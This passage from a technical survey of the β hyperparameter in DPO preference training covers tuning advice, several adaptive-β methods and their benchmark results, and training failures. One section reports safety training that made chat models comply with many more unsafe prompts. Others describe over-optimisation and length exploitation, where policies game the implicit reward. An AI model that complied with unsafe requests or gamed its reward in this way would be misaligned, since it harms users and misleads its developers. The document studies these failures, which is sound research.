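The model's accuracy in ranking held-out preference pairs is clearly unsuitable for choosing β. Liu and colleagues computed this accuracy both with the implicit reward and with the policy's own probabilities. The table shows their results for Mistral 7B.

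| β | Implicit reward ranks correctly | Policy's probabilities rank correctly | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | **16.25** |
| 0.005 | **76.6%** | **70.4%** | 12.36 |

Choosing β by ranking accuracy would have selected the model with the worst responses, because both kinds of ranking accuracy are highest at β = 0.005. For Tülu 2, the policy's probabilities ranked most pairs correctly at 0.005 even though the model had degenerated.

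### Comparisons between methods

A poorly chosen β can also distort research that uses DPO as a baseline. ORPO, a method without a reference model, scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 in a setup comparable to that of Liu and colleagues. This is higher than DPO's score with β = 0.1, both for the released Zephyr model (13.42) and for Liu and colleagues' own run (14.03), but lower than DPO's 16.25 with β = 0.01.

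The main comparison by Dutulescu and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their method, GAW-PO, reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected response that also seem useful for the chosen one. With β = 0.1 for both methods, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 on the 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.02. Lowering β to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average to 47.82, a gain six times as large as its advantage over DPO at β = 0.1. Ordinary DPO also improved when they lowered β to 0.02. GAW-PO at 0.002 still beat the best DPO run, so the method does seem to help, but the 0.97-point gap at β = 0.1 was measured with both methods far from their best settings.

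A claim that a new method beats DPO deserves little weight if the new method was tuned but DPO's β was left at 0.1. The comparison is more convincing if both methods had the same number of tuning runs.

### A tuning procedure

The appropriate β depends on whether the software sums or averages the log-ratios over the tokens in a response. The values below are for sums. For length-normalised DPO, which averages them, the equivalent β is the value below multiplied by the typical number of tokens in a response, so 0.03 becomes 9 for responses of 300 tokens.

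A good first grid is 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. Each value is about a third of the one before, because the optimal gap depends on 1/β. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 halves that gap, while going from 0.81 to 0.82 changes it by about 1%. If the best result is at the end of the grid, the grid needs another value beyond it. Raychev and colleagues stopped at 0.002 and Hiss and colleagues stopped at 5, both while the results were still improving, so neither experiment located an optimum.

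The learning rate and β are best tuned together, because with AdamW the learning rate controls how fast the policy moves and β controls when the gradient from each pair fades. A bad result at β = 0.03 may only mean that the learning rate was too high for such a weak penalty.

Learning rates from other people's recipes can also fail on new data. When Dutulescu and colleagues trained with SimPO at the official rate of 10⁻⁶, the model didn't learn, and they had to double the rate. For KTO, they followed TRL's advice not to exceed 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.1. When training all of a model's weights with DPO, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ are reasonable rates to try, but adapters usually need higher ones.

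Testing every combination of four values of β and three learning rates takes 12 runs. Trying all four values of β at the middle learning rate, then the best two at the other two rates, takes eight. Dutulescu and colleagues used about 40 GPU-hours for one run on Olmo 3 7B with 209,000 pairs, so eight such runs would take about 320 GPU-hours, compared with 480 for all 12. Training on a tenth of the pairs would save much more, though the best β tends to be smaller in a short run than in a long one. Short runs can rule out bad settings, but the final choice should come from full-length runs.

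It helps to save several checkpoints from each run, since the best stopping point can change with β. Validation loss can help to choose among checkpoints only if they have the same β.

For each promising checkpoint, one can estimate the KL divergence from the reference model by sampling the policy's responses to several hundred held-out prompts at temperature 1, computing log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for each response, and averaging the results. If the individual values have a standard deviation of 20 nats, 500 responses give a standard error of about 0.9 nats. The log-ratios in the training log don't measure this divergence, because they come from responses in the dataset, which the policy may no longer produce.

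When the divergence is small, this average can be negative by chance, although the true value never is. Replacing each token's log-ratio l with l + e^(−l) − 1 avoids the problem. The extra terms average to zero over tokens sampled from the policy, and the sum is never negative. Dividing the divergence by the number of tokens also helps, because a small β often makes responses longer. Responses from Liu and colleagues' Mistral model were 75% longer after DPO with β = 0.01 than before.

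Quality should be judged on tasks that were not used in training. For a chat model, the evaluation should include a length-corrected win rate and tests of abilities that the preference data may not cover, such as mathematics or code. Reading 50 responses side by side also helps, because it reveals problems that an Elo rating doesn't show, such as a repeated opening line. On 800 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a 2-point difference between two values of β is weak evidence. The best two settings should be run again with another random seed, and the final figure should come from a fresh set of prompts, because the top score from a dozen runs is partly due to luck.

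If several settings are equally good within that error, the one with the lowest KL divergence is the better choice because it has changed the model least, which reduces the risk of damage that the tests don't detect.

If only one run is possible, a β between 0.02 and 0.05 is probably a good choice for ordinary chat pairs with summed log-ratios and a fixed dataset. In the experiments on 7-billion-parameter models, 0.02 always did better than 0.1, but 0.01 harmed one of the models, so values nearer 0.05 leave some room for error. A β of 0.1 or more is safer if the labels come from a weak judge or if people would struggle to say which response is better.

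## Varying β by example, during training or after it

With a fixed β, DPO treats a pair in which one answer is dangerous the same as a pair that differs only in tone. Several groups have therefore let β vary between batches or pairs, updated the reference model during training, or changed the effective β after training. Most report higher scores than ordinary DPO, but not all compared their method with DPO at a tuned β.

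### β-DPO: adjusting β to the reward margin

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) started from an experiment with Pythia-1.4B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, where the two responses in a pair are often similar in quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the model's win rate from 42% to 33%. They then made the pairs easier to tell apart by replacing each rejected response with one from a supervised Pythia-2.8B model, and on these pairs a larger β helped. They argue that close pairs carry more information, so β should be small enough for the policy to learn from them, while obvious pairs mainly lead to overfitting.

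Their rule sets β for each batch:

β_batch = β_0 · (1 + α(M − M_0))

Here β_0 is the starting value, usually 0.1, M is the batch's average reward margin, and M_0 is a moving average of M over the batches so far. The coefficient α sets the strength of the adjustment, and values between 0.6 and 1 worked best. For example, if β_0 is 0.1, α is 0.6, M_0 is 1.0 and M is 1.5, β rises to 0.13 for that batch.

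β-DPO also filters outliers. It keeps 80% of each batch, drawn at random with probabilities that follow a normal curve around M_0, so pairs with extreme margins usually drop out. A very large positive margin suggests that the pair has nothing left to teach, and a very negative one suggests a wrong label.

Wu and colleagues also applied the same rule to each pair separately, and it did worse than a fixed β. On a dataset with 40% easy pairs, the win rate was 29% with a fixed β, 35% with a β for each batch and 17% with a β for each pair. They blame outliers, which push individual values of β to extremes. The printed formula also sets no lower limit on β. With α = 0.6, β becomes negative for any pair whose margin is more than 1.67 below the average, and a negative β trains the policy to prefer the rejected response. Code for the per-pair version needs a minimum β to prevent this.

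On the original dialogues, β-DPO raised the win rate of Pythia-2.8B from 51.5% to 57.1%. Varying β without the filter gave 55.2%, and the filter with a fixed β gave 53.4%. For the 410-million-parameter model, the filter accounted for most of the gain. The DPO baseline in these comparisons used β = 0.1. Since 0.1 worked better than 0.5 on the original pairs, a fixed value below 0.1 might have produced some of the improvement.

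### SP²DPO: setting β before training

The reward margin depends on the policy's current state, so it can be a poor guide to the quality of a pair. In SP²DPO, He and colleagues instead have language models read every pair before training. The annotating model estimates how large the difference in quality is (m) and how confident it is that the label is right (c), both from 0 to 1. The pair's β is then

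β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 · m · c

The standard version uses three annotating models with three prompts each. It takes the median over the prompts and averages over the models. Annotating the 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs therefore takes about 540,000 calls, but the resulting values can be reused in any number of training runs.

Suppose one pair contrasts a correct medicine dose with a dangerous one, and the annotator gives m = 0.9 and c = 0.9. Its β is 0.249. Another pair differs mainly in tone, with m = 0.3 and c = 0.4, so its β is 0.062. The table shows both pairs as their log-ratio gaps grow. "Push" is the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to the gap Δ, βσ(−βΔ).

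| Gap (nats) | Loss, clear pair | Loss, ambiguous pair | Push, clear pair | Push, ambiguous pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.124 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.429 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| 30 | 0.0006 | 0.143 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |

At the start of training, the clear pair has four times the influence of the ambiguous one. Once both gaps pass about 9 nats, the ambiguous pair has more influence, because the clear pair's loss is already close to zero. If both pairs had the same β and the clear pair's loss were multiplied by four, the ratio would stay at four whenever the gaps were equal. He and colleagues prove that fixed loss weights cannot reproduce the effect of different βs.

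The higher β also limits how far the policy separates the two medical answers. If 90% of people prefer the correct dose and 60% prefer the better tone, the optimal gaps under SP²DPO are 8.8 and 6.5 nats. Using β = 0.1 for both would give 22 and 4.1 nats. With SP²DPO, the policy learns clear preferences sooner, but at the optimum the gaps for clear and weak preferences differ less. Whether this is desirable depends on how long training lasts.

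He and colleagues tested four models on AlpacaEval 2. The figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | DPO, best of three βs | Random β per pair | SP²DPO, standard version | SP²DPO, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | – | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

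SP²DPO was compared with a DPO baseline whose β was tuned only over 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Fixed-β sweeps on UltraFeedback had found the best values at 0.01 and 0.02, and SP²DPO could use values as low as 0.03. Even so, the standard version of SP²DPO lost to tuned DPO on all three models with reported results. The best version beat tuned DPO on two of four models, but He and colleagues chose that version separately for each model, from at least nine candidates, by its score on the same benchmark. The annotations seem to contain useful information, since random values of β did worse than the standard version on every model where both were reported, but they haven't been shown to beat a good fixed β.

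### MixDPO: a distribution of β

MixDPO, from Imai and colleagues, doesn't decide which pairs are clear. It assumes that the strength of people's preferences varies and averages the predicted probability over a distribution of β:

L = −log E_β[σ(βΔ)]

All pairs share the same distribution of β, and training adjusts its parameters along with the policy. One version uses a log-normal distribution and estimates the average from 16 samples, which adds about 2% to the training time. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula, and adds about 10%. Both start with a mean β of about 0.12.

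The averaging matters most for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. For a pair with a gap of −100 nats, a fixed β of 0.12 gives a push of 0.12, the largest that this β allows. The starting gamma distribution gives a push of only about 0.017, because a weak preference can account for the surprising label. MixDPO is therefore less affected by mislabelled pairs, but it also learns less from the policy's worst errors.

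Imai and colleagues highlight their gain on PRISM, a dataset built to capture disagreement between people from different backgrounds. Against the supervised model, Pythia-2.8B won 51.1% of comparisons after DPO and 62.3% with the gamma version. Their appendix gives different results for the same models, 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for the gamma version, a gain about half as large. On Anthropic's dialogues, the gamma version did much worse than DPO (58.2% against 69.3%), while the log-normal version did slightly better (71.7%).

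DPO's β was fixed at 0.1 without tuning, while MixDPO could change its average β during training, so MixDPO's gains may partly reflect a better average. In the appendix, a log-normal distribution with fixed parameters reached 63.5% on PRISM, compared with 61.0% for the version that learned its parameters at the standard rate. This makes it doubtful that learning how much people differ caused the improvement.

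The learned values are also hard to interpret, because doubling every β and halving every gap leaves the loss unchanged. Imai and colleagues found more variation in β on PRISM than on Anthropic's dialogues, which fits the design of the datasets. But the absolute values depend partly on how quickly training changes β and the policy.

### TR-DPO: moving the reference

Another way to relax the penalty is to keep β fixed and update the reference model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed two versions of this method, TR-DPO. The hard update copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps. The soft update blends the weights at every step:

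new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference

After a hard update, every log-ratio is zero again. The update raises the gradient weight of a pair with a margin of 2 from 0.12 back to 0.5, so training again increases the margins of pairs it had nearly finished with. β now limits the distance from a recent policy instead of from the supervised model. If training reached the optimum in each of n stages, the result would match one stage with β/n, by the same argument as for repeated self-labelling.

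The soft update can weaken the reference even more. Gorbatovski and colleagues used α = 0.6 for their Pythia models. If the update happens at every step, as they describe it, the original reference has only 1% of the weight after five steps. The log-ratios then stay near zero, and the learning rate and the length of training are the main limits on the policy.

They tuned the DPO baseline for the Pythia models, choosing β = 0.05 after comparing several values. The results were mixed. With 2.8 billion parameters, the soft version won 42% of comparisons with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and lost 32%. With 6.9 billion it won 35% and lost 41%, and with 12 billion both versions narrowly lost on Reddit summaries. The gains were clearer on AlpacaEval 2 with a Llama 3 8B base model, where the length-controlled win rate was 18.2% for DPO, 27.3% for the soft version and 27.7% for the hard one. The DPO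 scores there came from the SimPO paper, for which DPO had also been tuned.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that lowering β can't replace updating the reference model during training, as TR-DPO does. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO and TR-DPO at several values of β and had GPT-4 rate the responses to 150 provocative prompts. The two methods got similar ratings at small KL divergences from the supervised model, but TR-DPO got higher ratings at large ones. Comparing the methods at similar KL divergences is the right approach, although 150 prompts of one type is a narrow test.

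In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with Gemma-2-2B and four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. TR-DPO moved further from the supervised model than DPO did, and at equal divergence it scored lower than their own method, ε-DPO. A moving reference is also less practical, because its log-probabilities can't be computed once and stored.

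### Changing β after training

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* shows how to approximate a policy with a different β without training it. The method follows from the closed-form policy, in which π_β is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Dividing β by a number λ raises the exponential to the power λ. Since exp(r/β) equals π_β/π_ref times a constant that depends only on the prompt, the new policy satisfies

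π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^λ = π_β(y|x)^λ · π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ)

The formula no longer contains the reward, so it requires only the reference model and the trained policy. With λ = 0 it gives the reference, with λ = 1 the trained policy, with λ = 0.5 a policy with twice the original β, and with λ = 2 one with half the original β.

The earlier case with three responses confirms this. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, and the reference gave them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each response, taking square roots and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.439, 0.362 and 0.199. Solving the original problem at β = 0.2 gives the same three numbers.

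For real responses, the rescaling would require a sum over every possible text. The method therefore mixes the models one token at a time. If h_θ and h_ref are the logits, the raw scores that the policy and the reference give to each possible next token, the method samples from

softmax(λ · h_θ + (1 − λ) · h_ref)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. This is an approximation, because rescaling at each token ignores how the choice affects the rest of the response. It also assumes that the trained policy is the optimum for its β. When training stops early, β/λ is only a label, and a real run at that β might end somewhere else.

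The tests compared mixed models with models retrained at each β, which avoids using an untuned baseline. One test used Reddit summaries and a T5-Large model trained by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. The win rates of mixed and retrained models agreed well for β between 0.01 and 0.2, and by both measures a β below 0.1 was better. Judging by the mixed models, a β above 0.1 was better when the model was trained with DPO instead. Accuracy at ranking preference pairs agreed less well for λ above 1, and with very large λ the text became incoherent.

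The method was also useful for Zephyr. Mixing its supervised and DPO models suggested that λ = 0.5 would score almost as well on MT-Bench as the released model, so the researchers retrained it at β = 0.2:

| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7% | 57.5% |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0% | 54.7% |

Doubling β preserved most of the supervised model's 36% score on school mathematics, with a small loss elsewhere. This result is a better reason to consider 0.2 for a chat model than the GPT-2 paraphrase experiment is.

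One training run and several rounds of sampling can replace most of a sweep over β. Values of λ below 1 are more reliable, so it makes sense to train at the low end of the β range. With a model trained at β = 0.03, setting λ to 0.3 approximates training at β = 0.1, and setting it to 0.1 approximates β = 0.3. If the low-β policy has degenerated, a higher starting β is safer. Sampling from the mixture requires both models in memory and takes about twice as long, so it is best used to find a promising β for a normal training run.

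### ε-DPO: testing each pair during training

Lee and colleagues use the same mixture during training to choose β for each pair. They consider a slightly smaller value, β/(1 + ε), and a slightly larger one, β/(1 − ε), with ε usually 0.01. They estimate how each change would affect the policy's preference for the chosen response, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), by mixing the logits with λ = 1 + ε and λ = 1 − ε. The pair gets the smaller β if this preference grows steadily as β falls, the larger β if it grows steadily as β rises, and the current β otherwise. After each update, the average β over the batch becomes the new starting value.

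With an exact mixture, the preference would be its value under the reference plus λΔ, so the test would only check whether the gap Δ is positive. Mixing token by token changes this. For small ε, the pair gets the smaller β if

Δ > K_w − K_l

where K_w and K_l are sums over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Each term is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference's predictions for that token. Longer responses have larger sums, so a long chosen response makes an increase in β more likely. This may explain one of Lee and colleagues' printed examples, in which the policy already strongly favours the chosen response but the test still raises β. The chosen response is about three times as long as the rejected one.

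On average, ε-DPO lowers β on pairs with large margins and raises it on confusing ones, the opposite of β-DPO. Raising β strengthens the push on a pair when its margin is below about 1.28 and weakens it above that point, so ε-DPO concentrates on the pairs that are hard for the policy. Lee and colleagues object that a large margin doesn't prove that a pair is good. In the largest-margin pair they print, the chosen response to a question about the singer Bessie Smith is little more than two links.

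Three of these methods have results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 in the same setting:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 |
| TR-DPO, hard update | 42.8 | 47.2 |
| TR-DPO, soft update | 43.5 | 46.8 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 |

The DPO baseline uses the best β that SimPO's developers found, so these gains deserve more weight than those over β = 0.1. The standard error from the choice of prompts is about 0.8 points for the length-controlled figures, but it doesn't include variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues also searched over four learning rates and three values of ε. On MT-Bench, ε-DPO and DPO both scored 8.0.

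On Mistral-7B-Instruct, whether β-DPO beats DPO depends on which DPO run it is compared with. Wu and colleagues report 23.6% for β-DPO and 21.0% for their own DPO run, but the tuned DPO baseline in the SimPO paper reached 26.8%. ε-DPO reached 35.6%. Lee and colleagues also tested every method on Gemma-2-2B with the same four values of β, and ε-DPO's best result beat DPO's best. That makes ε-DPO the best supported of the methods that adjust β during training.

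It is less clear that choosing β pair by pair causes the gain. Each adjustment is only about 1%, but the average carries over to the next batch. If 60% of pairs lower β and 40% raise it, β falls by 0.19% per update, and by more than half over the roughly 470 updates in an epoch of UltraFeedback. Using one β for all pairs and lowering it on the same schedule might work equally well and would be much simpler to implement.

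## Failures in DPO training and how far β prevents them

With a larger β, the gradient from a preference pair fades at a smaller gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. This prevents some failures but hardly affects others, because a policy can fail while staying close to the reference model, and the loss measures how far the policy has moved only on the responses in the dataset.

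### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen response often falls along with that of the rejected one. Pal and colleagues were among those who noticed this in early 2024, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). When this happens, the chosen reward in the training log is negative and falling while the margin grows. In the run with β = 0.083 discussed earlier, for example, the chosen responses ended about 61 nats below the reference.

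As the worked pairs showed, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can decrease even while both fall. The lost probability goes to other responses, which don't appear in the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses also falls on test data after DPO.

Some fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses is expected. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, note that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. These responses are then roughly samples from the reference, so their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which starts at zero and becomes negative whichever way the policy moves. In the paper's experiments, win rates rose at first as the KL divergence grew and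 only later fell.

A good response can also lose probability because the policy overrated it. According to a theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises a response's probability if its true win rate is higher than the policy implies, and lowers it if the true rate is lower. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons can therefore lose probability if the implicit reward predicts 90%.

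So a falling chosen reward isn't proof of damage. It matters where the probability goes.

### Why the opposite answer can gain

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced both kinds by training on one prompt each time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

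| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

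Earlier explanations attributed displacement to limited model capacity, or to interference between many training examples or tokens. None of these is necessary if displacement occurs with one prompt and one token.

Razin and colleagues start their explanation with how a model scores the next token. The model multiplies a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, by a vector for each token. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two token vectors have in common, which here is disagreement.

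In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate of each token vector is the strength of disagreement and the second is the plainness of the wording. The preferred token "No" is at (1, 1), the rejected token "Never" is at (2, −1), and "Yes" is at (−1, 1). Moving the hidden vector by the difference between "No" and "Never", (−1, 2), with the token vectors fixed, changes the score of "No" by +1, "Never" by −4 and "Yes" by +3. If the three tokens started at 60%, 10% and 30%, they end at 21%, 0.02% and 79%. The model now usually gives the wrong answer, even though the log-ratio gap has grown by 5 nats and, with β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474.

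For a single pair, β changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. With small steps of plain gradient descent, the policy therefore follows the same path for every β, which affects only how quickly and how far it moves. If training in the example had stopped at a gap of 1 nat, "No" would have fallen only to 55%. A larger β can reduce displacement by keeping the policy from moving as far, but it reduces useful movement too. Switching to the IPO loss doesn't solve the problem either, since Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with it.

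### Models that stopped refusing

The most worrying result comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more of the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties.

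After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop, because the training had no competing goal of helpfulness.

In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training therefore lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one, as with "No" and "Never", and some of that probability moved to answers that complied with the request.

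Pal and colleagues had suggested that displacement comes from pairs with few differences in wording, measured by edit distance. Razin and colleagues propose a measure based on the model's hidden vectors, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

Here H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is zero if the two sums are identical and negative if they point in unrelated directions. Computing it takes one pass through the dataset and requires no training.

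To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Edit distance didn't predict the outcome. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, so the researchers used a length-normalised score to filter the refusal data.

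They compared two remedies on that data. One adds a likelihood term for the chosen response to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w|x)

where α is the weight of the term. Pal and colleagues and several other groups had proposed versions of this. The added push on the chosen response doesn't fade as the margin grows, and a fall in both probabilities now raises the loss. It prevented the drop in refusals. The other remedy, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, raised refusal rates further.

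Filtering discarded most of the pairs, though. Keeping up to 15% of them gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept. That loss of data may be acceptable when a model can generate more pairs cheaply, but the likelihood term is easier to justify when the pairs need expensive human labels. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chat training, where DPO has worked well. The case for filtering is strongest for narrow datasets in which the two responses often have nearly the same meaning.

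### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in RLHF by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised against the second model, and compared the two models' scores.

Rafailov and colleagues found much the same pattern in DPO in 2024, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts.

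As KL divergence from the reference model increased, win rates rose and then fell. With small β, most runs were best after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model diverged much further from its reference than the larger models did and got worse almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower and showed little or no over-optimisation with the largest model.

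The win rates fit the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the model and data, and the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a peak exists, but only weak evidence that the curve has this particular form.

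A larger β helps here, up to the point where the policy hardly learns. The sweep by Dutulescu and colleagues in 2026 had a similar peak on a newer model and on benchmarks with correct answers, so the pattern isn't specific to Pythia or to GPT-4 as the judge. But the best stopping point varies. Zephyr's chat score was highest after three epochs, while many of the Pythia runs did best after a quarter of an epoch. Among Pythia runs of the same model size, neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate.

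Rafailov and colleagues offer one explanation of why a small β is riskier. When DPO is analysed token by token, a small β makes the value of a partial response depend mostly on its highest-rated continuations. Suppose the model overrates one possible next token by 1, and the reference model picks that token 1% of the time. The value of the text before it rises by 0.017 with β = 1, 0.54 with β = 0.1 and 0.95 with β = 0.01. The error then spreads backwards to earlier tokens.

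A larger β didn't remove the problem in their toy experiment. They trained a small network, which made a sequence of three-way choices, on a single preference pair. At β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three losses moved a large share of the probability to sequences absent from the data. Repeated DPO runs differed a lot, as expected when many policies have the same loss. A single pair is an extreme case, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

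### A stronger penalty than KL

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is the KL penalty itself. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio z = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). A response that becomes 1,000 times as likely therefore enters that average as only 6.9 nats, even though data from the reference model contains very little information about such a rare response.

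They replace KL with a penalty based on χ² divergence, which averages z itself, so the same response contributes 1,000. In the loss, this means replacing log z with

φ(z) = z + log z

for both responses, and clipping the resulting margin to a fixed range. They call the method χPO. The logarithm remains because a pure χ² penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the step that turns a reward into a policy formula then fails.

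If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. With the χ² term, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the reference policy covers the policy one hopes to match, whereas DPO needs good coverage of every policy under consideration. They also construct a case in which DPO fails at every β, because each value either permits over-optimisation or keeps the policy too close to the reference, so tuning β can't be a complete solution.

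The guarantee assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the reference model, which isn't true of most borrowed datasets, and that differences in implicit reward stay bounded even for responses outside the data. χPO's loss resists large increases in the probability of responses in the dataset, but when both responses in a pair become less likely, the terms for those responses provide no more protection than DPO's. When a response is far less likely under the trained model than under the reference, z is almost zero and φ(z) is almost the same as log z. For the chosen responses at −61 nats in the earlier run, χPO's loss would be practically identical to DPO's.

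Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO with an added likelihood term lacks their guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Language models with a fixed architecture don't meet this condition. The proof concerns the worst case, so it is consistent with Razin and colleagues' success with such a term, but it would be unwise to expect the term to prevent over-optimisation in general.

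### Growing response length

Preference datasets often favour longer responses, and DPO can exaggerate this. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that responses kept getting longer during DPO training even after the win rate stopped improving.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length predicts its implicit reward. They sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted a line that predicted each response's log-ratio from its number of tokens. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and it also explained more when β was large. They suggest that a model learns the simplest feature of the data first when it has little capacity or when a large β keeps it close to the reference model.

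A larger β is therefore a doubtful remedy. It may keep responses shorter by keeping the policy near the reference, but more of the remaining change may then be about length. (The fit measures how closely reward follows length, not how long the responses are.)

Park and colleagues add a length correction to the DPO objective to counter length bias. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, length-corrected win rates improved. But the correction did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, and at low KL divergence the model did worse than with ordinary DPO. Length seems to be only one of several features that DPO can exploit. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses in the data addresses length bias more directly, and length-normalised DPO is another option if β is rescaled to match.

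### Confident errors

A confident wrong answer does more harm than an uncertain one, because a system that sends only uncertain answers to a person for review will miss it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts confident errors on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It defines an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95.

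Across five pairs of models, the pretrained versions gave confident wrong answers to 0.2–0.5% of questions, and the instruction-tuned versions did so for 2.5–9.3%. Instruction tuning includes supervised fine-tuning and sometimes reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the increase comes from DPO.

In a separate experiment published in September 2026, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch at three values of β. Calibration error is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

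| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.25% | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| β = 0.05 | 7.64% | 46.8% | 0.389 |
| β = 0.1 | 7.32% | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| β = 0.2 | 7.16% | 47.4% | 0.370 |

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 avoided 106 confident errors out of about 1,700. All three measures improved with each increase in β, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Most of the confident errors existed before DPO, and we would not expect any β to remove them. Accuracy and calibration were still slightly worse at β = 0.2 than before training.

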